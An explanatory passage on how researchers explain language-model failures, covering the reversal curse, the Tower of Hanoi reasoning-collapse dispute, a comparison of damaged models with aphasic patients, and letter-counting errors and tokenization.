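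| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. But models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they did not lack the necessary logic.

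GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. This result is more tentative because Berglund and colleagues did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

They only briefly sketched the cause. When a model learns from "A is B", the change to its weights depends on how well it predicted B from A, and nothing in that step trains it to recall A from B. Zhu and colleagues later made this precise for a simplified one-layer transformer, in an analysis that Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Training on "A is B" increases W(A→B), the weight by which A in the input raises the score of B as the output. The reverse question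 depends on W(B→A), a separate weight that this training does not increase, so the model does no better than guessing.

On this account, three things contribute to the failure: the data contain only one order, the objective is to predict what comes next, and the design keeps the two weights separate. Researchers have since tried to change each of them.

### Remedies through data

Berglund and colleagues added other facts in both orders, hoping the model would pick up the general pattern, but it did not. More paraphrases, a question-and-answer format and a larger dataset did not help either.

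Training on the missing order works much better. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, reversing the word order but leaving chosen strings such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. So transformers can store a fact in a way that lets them retrieve it in either direction. But these remedies supply the missing direction, so they do not explain why learning a fact in one direction failed to teach the model the other.

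In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test, because they left the reversed facts out of the training data. They trained a small Llama model on facts about 100 made-up married couples, such as "The husband of Alice is Bob", without changing the architecture or the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). They also added questions with trivial answers, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is?" (Alice) and "The name of Bob is?" (Bob). Accuracy on reversed questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%.

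This shows that changing the data alone can affect the failure, even without adding the reversed facts. But the remedy is fragile. When Ma and colleagues replaced the question about Alice's husband with the plainer "The name of Alice is?", the model never learned to reverse. It also tended to learn a shortcut and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% for one-token names (the researchers used numbers) to 10% for three-token names. The tokenizer determines how many tokens a name has and is part of the architecture, so even this remedy does not depend on data alone.

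### Remedies through the objective

The case for blaming the objective rests on a simple identity. The probability of A and B occurring together can be written in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B)

The two products are equal, but a model trained on "A is B" from left to right is trained only on the first. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue that this is an inherent failure of next-token prediction. They report that using larger models, reversing tokens or simply allowing attention in both directions does not reliably solve it, but that training the model to predict in many different orders helps considerably. Their finding about reversed tokens seems to conflict with the success of Golovneva and colleagues, perhaps because Golovneva's team kept names intact.

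Early evidence for this view came from comparing models trained with different objectives. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. But the method also let tokens attend to later ones, so it changed both the training objective and how information flows through the network.

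Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, came closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. They kept the left-to-right attention of Google's Gemma 3 but trained the model to reproduce each fact after seeing a copy with some words blanked out, so it sometimes had to fill in A after seeing B. On facts about fictitious celebrities, reversal accuracy rose from near zero to 45.0%. When they never blanked out A, accuracy fell to 0%, even though the model still had to fill in other words.

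They also looked at what had changed inside the model. If it had learned to store the fact once, in a form it could use in either direction, its activations for "A is B" and "B is A" should have been similar. They were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. The model therefore seems to have stored two separate entries, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. Nobody could have inferred this from the training objective alone, which supports Kelly's complaint about descriptions that only name the training pressure.

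### Remedies through the architecture

Another approach is to use a different kind of model. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested one, LLaDA, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA supplied the next line correctly in 48.8% of cases and the previous line in 42.4%, while GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. The gap between the two directions is much smaller for LLaDA, but mainly because it did much worse than GPT-4o going forwards. It did only eight points better going backwards. The two models also differ in their data, objective and attention, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that masked diffusion models still show some reversal failures.

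Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in the usual explanation of why diffusion models do better. Filling in the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to recover A from a B that comes later. The reverse question, "B is ___", puts B first, and the objective alone does not explain why the lesson should carry over. In a one-layer model, the answer lies in how B contributes to the score for A:

contribution = α · Y(A, B)

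Here Y(A, B) is how strongly B supports A, and α is the blank's attention weight on B. Under some position encodings, position affects only α, so training on one order strengthens the same Y that is used to answer the reverse question. If the network adds position information to the token itself, B's contribution depends on its position, and less of the learning transfers.

To test this, they trained one-layer diffusion models on ten-token sequences that always had A before B, changing only the position encoding. All the models were over 98% accurate in the trained order. In reverse order, accuracy was 11.5% with learned absolute positions, 43.1% with RoPE and 99.8% with ALiBi, the encoding whose distance penalty stops attention heads from picking up distant tokens in long texts. The data and the objective were the same every time, so an explanation based only on training would not predict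 these differences. But the models were tiny and the sequences artificial, so the experiment does not show that switching an ordinary chatbot to ALiBi would help.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also blame the architecture, suggesting that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and mix different concepts together. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict internal representations, and overcame the curse without specialised data or attention to later tokens. But their approach changes both the model's design and what it has to predict, so it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

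The reversal curse therefore cannot be explained at a single level. Changing the data, the objective or the position encoding can each make a large difference while the other two stay the same, so which one counts as the cause depends on what one treats as fixed. A developer committed to an existing architecture will reasonably treat the curse as a training problem, but someone designing a new model can also change the architecture. If the training text for a fact linking A and B usually puts A first, a left-to-right model may be unable to recall A when given B. Users can avoid this problem by putting the fact in the prompt.

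### When "it was trained to" explains nothing

Developers train models in so many ways that, once we know what a model did, we can nearly always find something in its training to explain it. If a chatbot guesses when it is unsure, we can say that its training rewarded guessing, and if it declines to answer, that its training penalised falsehoods. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge in *Embers of Autoregression* that explanations based on goals can be incomplete or misleading, and cite Gould and Lewontin's 1979 critique of such explanations in biology.

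The problem can arise even in careful work. McCoy and colleagues' study of o1 gives reasons to expect both less sensitivity to probability, because OpenAI had trained the model to reason, and some remaining sensitivity, because the model had probably also learned to predict text. Accuracy improved, some sensitivity remained, and the researchers found both results consistent with their approach. It is hard to think of a result that would have been inconsistent with it. Their 2023 prediction was easier to refute, because it would have failed if GPT-4 had made just as many mistakes on likely sentences as on shuffled ones.

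If models had not shown the reversal curse, training could have been used to explain that too. People often state the same fact in both orders, so a model might have learned from its data that facts can be reversed, and Berglund and colleagues say that a good learner would have done so. The explanation based on the training objective became more than hindsight once it ruled out a possible result. If a model can recall A from B only after being trained to predict A, then reversal should fail whenever A is never a target. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that accuracy did fall to zero in that case. A stronger version holds that the model must see the reversed fact itself, but Ma and colleagues later observed correct reversals in about half of their test questions without the model having seen the reversed fact.

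## What follows if a failure is described as behaviour or as thinking?

Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse as a behaviour, in which models trained on "A is B" could not supply A when asked about B. A cognitive description would be that the models don't understand that "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact. This goes further because it predicts what the models will do in situations nobody has tested yet. If it were right, they would also fail when the fact appears in their prompt. They don't, so the description is wrong. A narrower one, that the models understand the relation but cannot recall A from B, fits both results.

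Researchers often combine the two kinds of description by giving a pattern in a model's outputs a cognitive name. For example, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) defines reasoning as the ability to produce a sequence of valid steps from a starting state to a goal, and "reasoning collapse" as a sharp drop in performance as problems get harder. Anyone can check for such a collapse by marking the answers. The paper also predicts an abrupt collapse if the model relies on "heuristic pattern matching", but a drop in scores does not establish that the model arrives at its answers that way.

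### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. People who play against a chess computer take the intentional stance. They can't calculate its next move from the voltages in its chips, and few know its program, but they can ask what a good player who wanted to win would do.

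All three stances can be applied to a language model, though the physical stance is unworkable in practice. McCoy and colleagues took something like the design stance when they used the training objective to predict errors on ciphers. A user who expects an assistant to search for cheap flights because it "wants" to help is taking the intentional stance.

Does a system that we can predict in this way really have beliefs? Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides that observers can only make educated guesses about. On the second, having a belief is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on interpretation. Dennett takes something from each view, arguing that we see beliefs only by adopting the intentional stance, but that whether the stance yields correct predictions is objective.

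Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth by calculating the motions of particles. A human overhears half of a phone call and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, but only by a vast calculation, and the human's success looks miraculous to them. They have missed patterns in human affairs that "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor" (from a passage on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance*).

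Predictions also have to be better than those we could make without mentioning beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, Dennett defends the intentional stance by arguing that no other stance would work so well, which sceptics deny.

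This test is harder to apply to failures. When we take the intentional stance, we assume that an agent acts sensibly, so to predict a mistake we have to attribute a particular false belief or odd desire to it. If we choose that belief or desire after seeing the mistake, we can find one to fit any output, just as we can always say "it was trained to", unless we also require it to predict something further.

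### The case for studying behaviour first

Some researchers think the study of language models should begin with the models' behaviour. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023), Ari Holtzman and co-authors argue that researchers first need to work out which behaviours need explaining. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), Holtzman and Tan defend experiments that vary only a model's input and observe its output. They argue that if we discovered an intelligent alien species, playing cards with it could teach us things that would be hard to learn by dissection.

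Holtzman and Tan distinguish "prompt science" from "prompt engineering", the search for wording that gets better results, whether or not anyone understands why. Prompt science has to make claims that could turn out false, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves scores on maths problems. Researchers discovered the value of written reasoning this way, and Holtzman and Tan also cite the reversal curse as an example. Work on model internals often follows such discoveries. For example, researchers first noticed that transformers copy earlier text, and later characterised the attention heads that help transformers do it.

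A common objection is that small changes in wording can drastically change a model's answers. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is informative. A misplaced comma may seem meaningless to us, but a model may have learned from its training text that such commas tend to appear with wrong answers.

This is a good case for using behaviour to find what needs explaining, but a weaker one for using behaviour alone to explain it, because two different causes can produce the same error. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make the same point about successes: a model may solve a task as well as people do while using different representations or search strategies. They recommend comparing models that differ in architecture or training, or that have had parts removed, to learn which features a behaviour depends on. Holtzman and Tan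 would probably not object, since they regard prompting and the study of internals as complementary.

Sometimes a better behavioural experiment can separate the causes. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss tests in which a model has to say what a character believes. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and would believe it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, failed this one.

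A language model that fails Ullman's test with a transparent bag might be unable to represent other people's beliefs, or it might not have worked out that people can see into the bag. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and colleagues, who spelled out what the transparency implied. Many of the errors on Ullman's tests then disappeared, which suggests that gaps in knowledge about the world had caused them.

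### Competence and performance

The popcorn test shows why we need to separate competence from performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction about speakers, who know the grammar of their language but still garble sentences when tired or distracted. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), arguing that a fair comparison has to allow for the different constraints on people and machines.

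Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes in judging whether a language model has an ability. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to overlook something incidental to the ability that prevents the model from showing it, such as an unclear instruction or a limit on answer length. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a model has an ability merely because it does the task differently from a person.

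A model's defenders could also misuse the distinction by blaming every failure on the test conditions. To make that explanation testable, they need to name the obstacle and predict that performance will recover without it, as it often did when Pi and colleagues explained the transparent bag. Successes need similar scrutiny, because a model may have seen the test during training. GPT-4 did as well as people on published false-belief tests, but Keller and Eisenmann note that those tests were probably in its training data. It scored about 10 percentage points below people on a newly written set of false-belief tests.

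### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Apple researchers tested reasoning models like o1 on puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty without changing the rules and check every move with a program.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 need 1,023. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the fourth puzzle, Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

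The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, using 25 attempts for each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

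Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the tests. The original study had counted failures on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs against the models, but these puzzles have no solution if the boat holds three people. Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short, and quoted an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, they did very well, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

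Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about length also fits poorly with where the errors occurred. By Lawsen's estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for the moves of a 12-disk puzzle, but most models collapsed before nine disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would leave an answer incomplete, but it would not explain an illegal move so early in the solution.

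Lawsen's programming test shows something different from the original test, because writing a procedure is a different ability from carrying it out over hundreds of moves. Programs that solve Hanoi are also common, so a model might have recalled one from its training data instead of working it out. If a person explained the rule perfectly and then slipped at move 40, we would call that a mistake in execution and would not conclude that they couldn't reason. Shojaee and colleagues count reliable execution as part of reasoning, so some of the dispute is about what "reasoning" means.

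### Later tests of the collapse

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and still ran into trouble at about eight disks. This suggests that long answers were not the main obstacle. The model did much better on solvable River Crossing puzzles, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Puzzles with only four or five pairs and a boat for three were harder for it, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model move one disk at a time and see the result, but this did not delay the collapse on Hanoi either.

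By contrast, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce one move and the new position. The system discarded badly formatted or overlong replies, then kept asking until one answer led every other by three votes. If each reply is right with probability p, errors are independent, and there is only one rival answer, the chance of getting all s moves right with a required lead of k votes is

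P(all correct) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the probability of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. Without voting, it is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The result refutes any claim that language models cannot carry out long procedures, at least if we count the whole arrangement of calls and votes as a language model. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result does not show that the model could have found it.

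Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of the collapse that does not involve reasoning at all. They gave three models a simple rule for choosing each Hanoi move and asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They propose that attention is slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up over a long input or output, and that the model picks a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The predicted accuracy is

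a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. If q is 2, this simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is above 99.99% at 30 moves, 63% at 100 and about 11% at 300. Accuracy collapses even though the model works the same way throughout, so an abrupt drop is poor evidence that the model was relying on superficial patterns.

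The formula fitted the data well for most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but did fit when they made the model follow a fixed method. They did not look inside the models, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit even if the proposed cause is wrong. Better evidence comes from a remedy their explanation suggested. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, which should make it easier to attend to the right one. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt.

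The same kind of wrong answer can have different causes in different puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a move from updating the position afterwards. Most errors on Hanoi came from choosing the wrong move, while most errors on Checkers Jumping came from updating the position incorrectly, often in long runs of identical pieces. A developer might therefore try numbering the checkers, but that would help little with Hanoi, where the disks are already numbered.

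Overall, these experiments support the original behavioural finding that the models of 2025 failed on long puzzles when they had to produce the moves without much help, but not the conclusion that the models had reached a fundamental barrier to reasoning. The puzzle sizes at which they failed are also a poor guide to current models, since time horizons on METR's tasks have kept doubling.

### Comparing models with aphasic patients

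People also describe failures by comparing models with human patients, which suggests that the two fail for similar reasons. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested one such comparison in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. Aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, often makes it hard to name things. In existing data, 88 people with aphasia after a stroke had named 175 pictures. The researchers damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as well as text, by adding random noise to its weights, and had it name the same pictures about 37 million times under different kinds of damage.

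In a standard account of picture naming, people first select a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA produces tokens, and its architecture has no stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", would occur on the same pictures in the model and the patients. They predicted no such overlap for errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat", and made no firm prediction about non-words or failures to respond.

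The table shows how closely the rates for individual pictures matched, measured by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Response | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | match | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning | match | 0.32 |
| Related in both meaning and sound | match | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | match | 0.44 |
| Non-word | unclear | 0.35 |
| No response | unclear | 0.42 |
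| Real word related in sound ("formal" error) | no match | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target (neologism) | no match | 0.08 |

The study reports that six of eight "error categories" matched, but one of the six is correct naming, so five of seven kinds of error matched. The correlations for the other two categories were not statistically significant, as predicted. But the prediction was not entirely blind, because the team had already found in earlier work that the damaged model produced too few formal errors.

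The evidence for a clean split is also weaker than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for formal errors runs up to 0.26, and the one for errors of meaning starts at 0.17, so the two overlap. The architecture has no stage for sounds, but a model could still learn something about them from spelling and rhyme in its training text. Yang and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by adding a component that handles sounds and seeing whether the formal errors begin to match.

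The high correlations show that the model and the patients had trouble with similar pictures, but they did not necessarily fail in the same way. When the researchers compared the most common error on each picture, leaving out failures to respond, the model's never matched the patients'. The researchers think patients produce non-words because they have trouble assembling sounds, while the model produces them on the same pictures because it has trouble selecting a word.

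Saying that the model "has aphasia" would lead to several wrong conclusions. Some of the patients received a therapy that works on the sounds of words, but the model has no corresponding stage to treat. Changes in the patients' accuracy over time did not correlate with changes in the amount of noise needed to make the model imitate them, so the comparison does not extend to recovery. It also does not apply to everyday mistakes by an ordinary model, because the correlation for correct naming was only 0.13 before the researchers added noise.

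### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against such conclusions in the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers would call a procedure UNDERSTAND, and then they and their readers would credit it with understanding. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that programmers use a meaningless label such as G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the procedure understood anything.

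The Apple study measures "reasoning effort" by the number of tokens that a model writes before its answer. This number falls on the hardest puzzles, which sounds like a student giving up. A student who gives up usually knows that the problem is too hard, can say so, and might continue if offered a reward. The token count doesn't show that a model has any of these traits. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that a drop in tokens reflects an "implicit recognition" that the task is infeasible. One could test this by asking the model beforehand which puzzles it expects to solve and checking whether its answers predict the drop.

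Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes a similar point about the word "know". People who know that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon can usually check this against the world and change their minds, whereas a bare language model that gives the same answer only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan accepts "know" as a natural and convenient shorthand, and accepts that it may fit better when the model is part of a larger system that can consult outside sources.

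A cognitive word can be useful if we test each of its implications separately. Meyerson and colleagues say that their model sometimes got "confused", by which they mean a specific pattern of errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and badly formatted replies were also more likely to be wrong. The researchers could therefore discard long or badly formatted replies and ask again without assuming that the model noticed its confusion.

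## How can rival explanations be tested? The case of counting

Meyerson and colleagues could discard unreliable replies without knowing what made them unreliable, but finding the cause of an error takes a different kind of experiment. Suppose a model says that "strawberry" contains two r's. One person blames the tokenizer, another blames a computation in one of the last layers, and a third thinks the model would have answered correctly if asked to spell the word first. Each explanation predicts that a particular change will remove the error, so we can make the changes one at a time and see which prediction holds.

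### Changing one stage at a time

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, X is a cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. The intervention must not affect Y except through X. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm.

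Boman proposes a similar method for language models. The proposal divides the path from prompt to answer into seven stores, called tapes, which include the raw text, the tokens, the activations and the scores for the next token. An experimenter changes one of them, lets the rest of the process run, and compares error rates:

Δ = error rate without the change − error rate with the change

For counting, the main suspects and the matching tests are as follows.

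| If the error comes from | this change should remove it |
|---|---|
| the format of the input | separating the items with commas instead of spaces |
| the tokenizer | supplying the same text as different tokens |
| a computation in some layer | ablating that component or replacing its output |
| decoding (how the program picks a token from the scores) | picking differently from the same scores |
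| the instructions | asking the model to list the items before it counts them |

A positive Δ shows that the error rate is sensitive to the change. As Boman points out, it does not show that the changed stage is the only cause, because changing one stage also alters everything after it. A change can also reduce errors regardless of their cause, as access to a database would for invented references. Asking for a list, for example, might help both a model with a faulty late layer and one that never computed the count.

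Boman's paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have tried most of these changes.

### Does tokenization remove the letters?

The popular account is that models miscount letters because they receive tokens instead of letters. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the network receives an embedding for each chunk with no spelling attached. But, as mentioned earlier, a model could still add up the letter counts of its tokens. Boman proves that this gives the right total, where # is the number of times the letter occurs:

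#(text) = #(token 1) + #(token 2) + … + #(token n)

For the r's in "strawberry", this gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

Learning the letter counts of every token takes some work. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, and finds that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 distinct tokens for them. People can get the sum wrong too. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the tokens as "str", "raw" and "berry", which contain four r's in total, although "strawberry" has three.

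At least one trained model does a sum of this kind. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found that it adds up token lengths into a running character count, and confirmed this by intervening on the model's activations. However, line breaking needs only the length of each token, not the number of r's in it.

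The cleanest test of the tokenizer keeps the text the same and changes only the tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) explains that if every version decodes to the same string, any difference in the answers must come from the tokenization. Putting hyphens between the letters is a poorer test because it also changes and lengthens the text.

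Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran the cleaner test on Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,001 strings of five to ten characters that each have their own token in Llama's vocabulary, and asked how often the most common letter occurred in each. Llama was right 66.5% of the time with the normal tokens and 73.5% of the time when given the same strings as single letters, without retraining. This makes Boman's Δ about 0.07.

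Tokenization therefore accounts for some of the errors, but Llama still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong when every letter had its own token. The test may understate the effect of tokenization, because Llama had never been trained on text split this way, and single-letter tokens lowered its scores on nearly all of the 20 general benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues tried.

Conde and colleagues changed GPT-4o's training but not its tokenizer. The model at first miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 English words. After fine-tuning on counting the r's in a different set of words, it miscounted only 0.74%. Since the tokens stayed the same, they cannot have made the task impossible. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. That would not explain why its errors on the letter m also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, while its errors on the letter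 a hardly changed. The model may have learned something more general about counting, but if so, it is unclear why it did not get better at counting a's.

### What predicts a wrong count?

If tokenization were the main cause, properties of the tokens should predict which words a model gets wrong. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this on seven models with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. When the models had to count a given letter, correctness had an average correlation of −0.307 with the true count, so they did worse when the letter occurred more often. Correctness had a correlation of −0.209 with word length and only −0.048 with the number of tokens.

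This result is evidence against the idea that cutting a word into more pieces makes its letters hard to count. It does not prove that larger counts are harder to work out. Uzan and Pinter found that the models tended to undercount, and a model that outputs "1" too often will be wrong more often when the true count is higher.

Tokens mattered more when the models had to say where in a word a letter was. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter best predicted errors, with correlations of −0.245 for a letter's first occurrence and −0.259 for its last. This is probably because counting requires only one number per token, whereas finding a position requires knowing the order of the letters within the token.

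In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) describe another error in which tokens seem to matter. They asked models to replace certain words in news articles, and the models sometimes produced the same word from different tokens. For example, a model might replace the single token for "unbelievable" with "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call these phantom edits and suggest that the model treats the new tokens as a new word. When they blocked the alternative tokens, the models often produced a real replacement. This supports their explanation, but blocking a word's tokens would push a model towards a different word even if it had simply failed to follow the instruction.

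Tokenizers split random strings into more pieces than common words, so random strings offer another way to test the role of tokens. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on counting the items in lists of 3 to 15. All seven did better with random strings than with common words, although the random strings took about four times as many tokens. Qwen 2.5-32B rose from 70% to 92%, and OLMo 2-32B from 30% to 45%. More tokens therefore do not in themselves make a list harder to count. Random strings may have helped because they are easier to tell apart.

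The models also failed in different ways on identical prompts. Qwen 2.5-32B always counted lists of ten common words correctly but was right only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. Llama 3.1-70B usually undercounted. If all the models had the same trouble taking in the list, we would expect their errors to be more alike.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) also found that random strings were often easier, but drew the opposite conclusion. They gave eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters several character tasks, including stating the length of a string. English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings only 1.9, so the researchers argue that random strings are easier because more of their characters are visible to the model.

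Another of their results fits poorly with the explanation that tokens conceal characters. With reasoning switched off, accuracy on the length of English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. If concealed characters were the problem, one-token words should be among the hardest, since none of their characters has its own token. The decline may simply be an effect of length, since longer words have more tokens. Length could also explain why random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, because the strings had only 1.9 characters per token and so would usually be shorter.

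### Ten apples

Researchers who look inside models often distinguish two kinds of counting failure. In a representation failure, the model never works out the count. In an expression failure, the count is present in the model's activations but does not reach the answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, argues that some models have expression failures.

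The prompt contained the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times it appeared. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly (the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions). Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Random sampling did not cause the errors, because the program always picked the highest-scoring token and ten runs gave identical answers. Uneven tokenization was not the cause either, because every "apple" was one token.

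Another possible explanation was that the models attended to only a few of the ten identical words and missed the rest. Venkatesh tested this by measuring the entropy of attention from the last position over the list, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. Entropy was 2.05 to 2.17 in the three models that failed, and 2.04 and 2.13 in the two that succeeded. This rules out a general collapse of attention, though individual heads could still have contributed to the error.

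Venkatesh then trained a probe on each layer to predict the count from the activations at the last position. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² (where 1 means a perfect prediction) was above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding, including the layers where the wrong answer appeared. But there were only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and each extra word also made the prompt one token longer. The probe may therefore have detected the prompt's length rather than the number of apples.

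Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer came from. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see which token would score highest there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before layer 14's MLP and 8 after it. The other two failing models also settled on their wrong answers at a late MLP, between 85% and 93% of the way through the network. Venkatesh concludes that the late MLP overwrites a correct count.

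The logit lens results do not quite support that conclusion. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number before the MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number before the final change was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, which was correct for only one of those lengths. The probe could recover the correct count, but the model was not generally about to output it.

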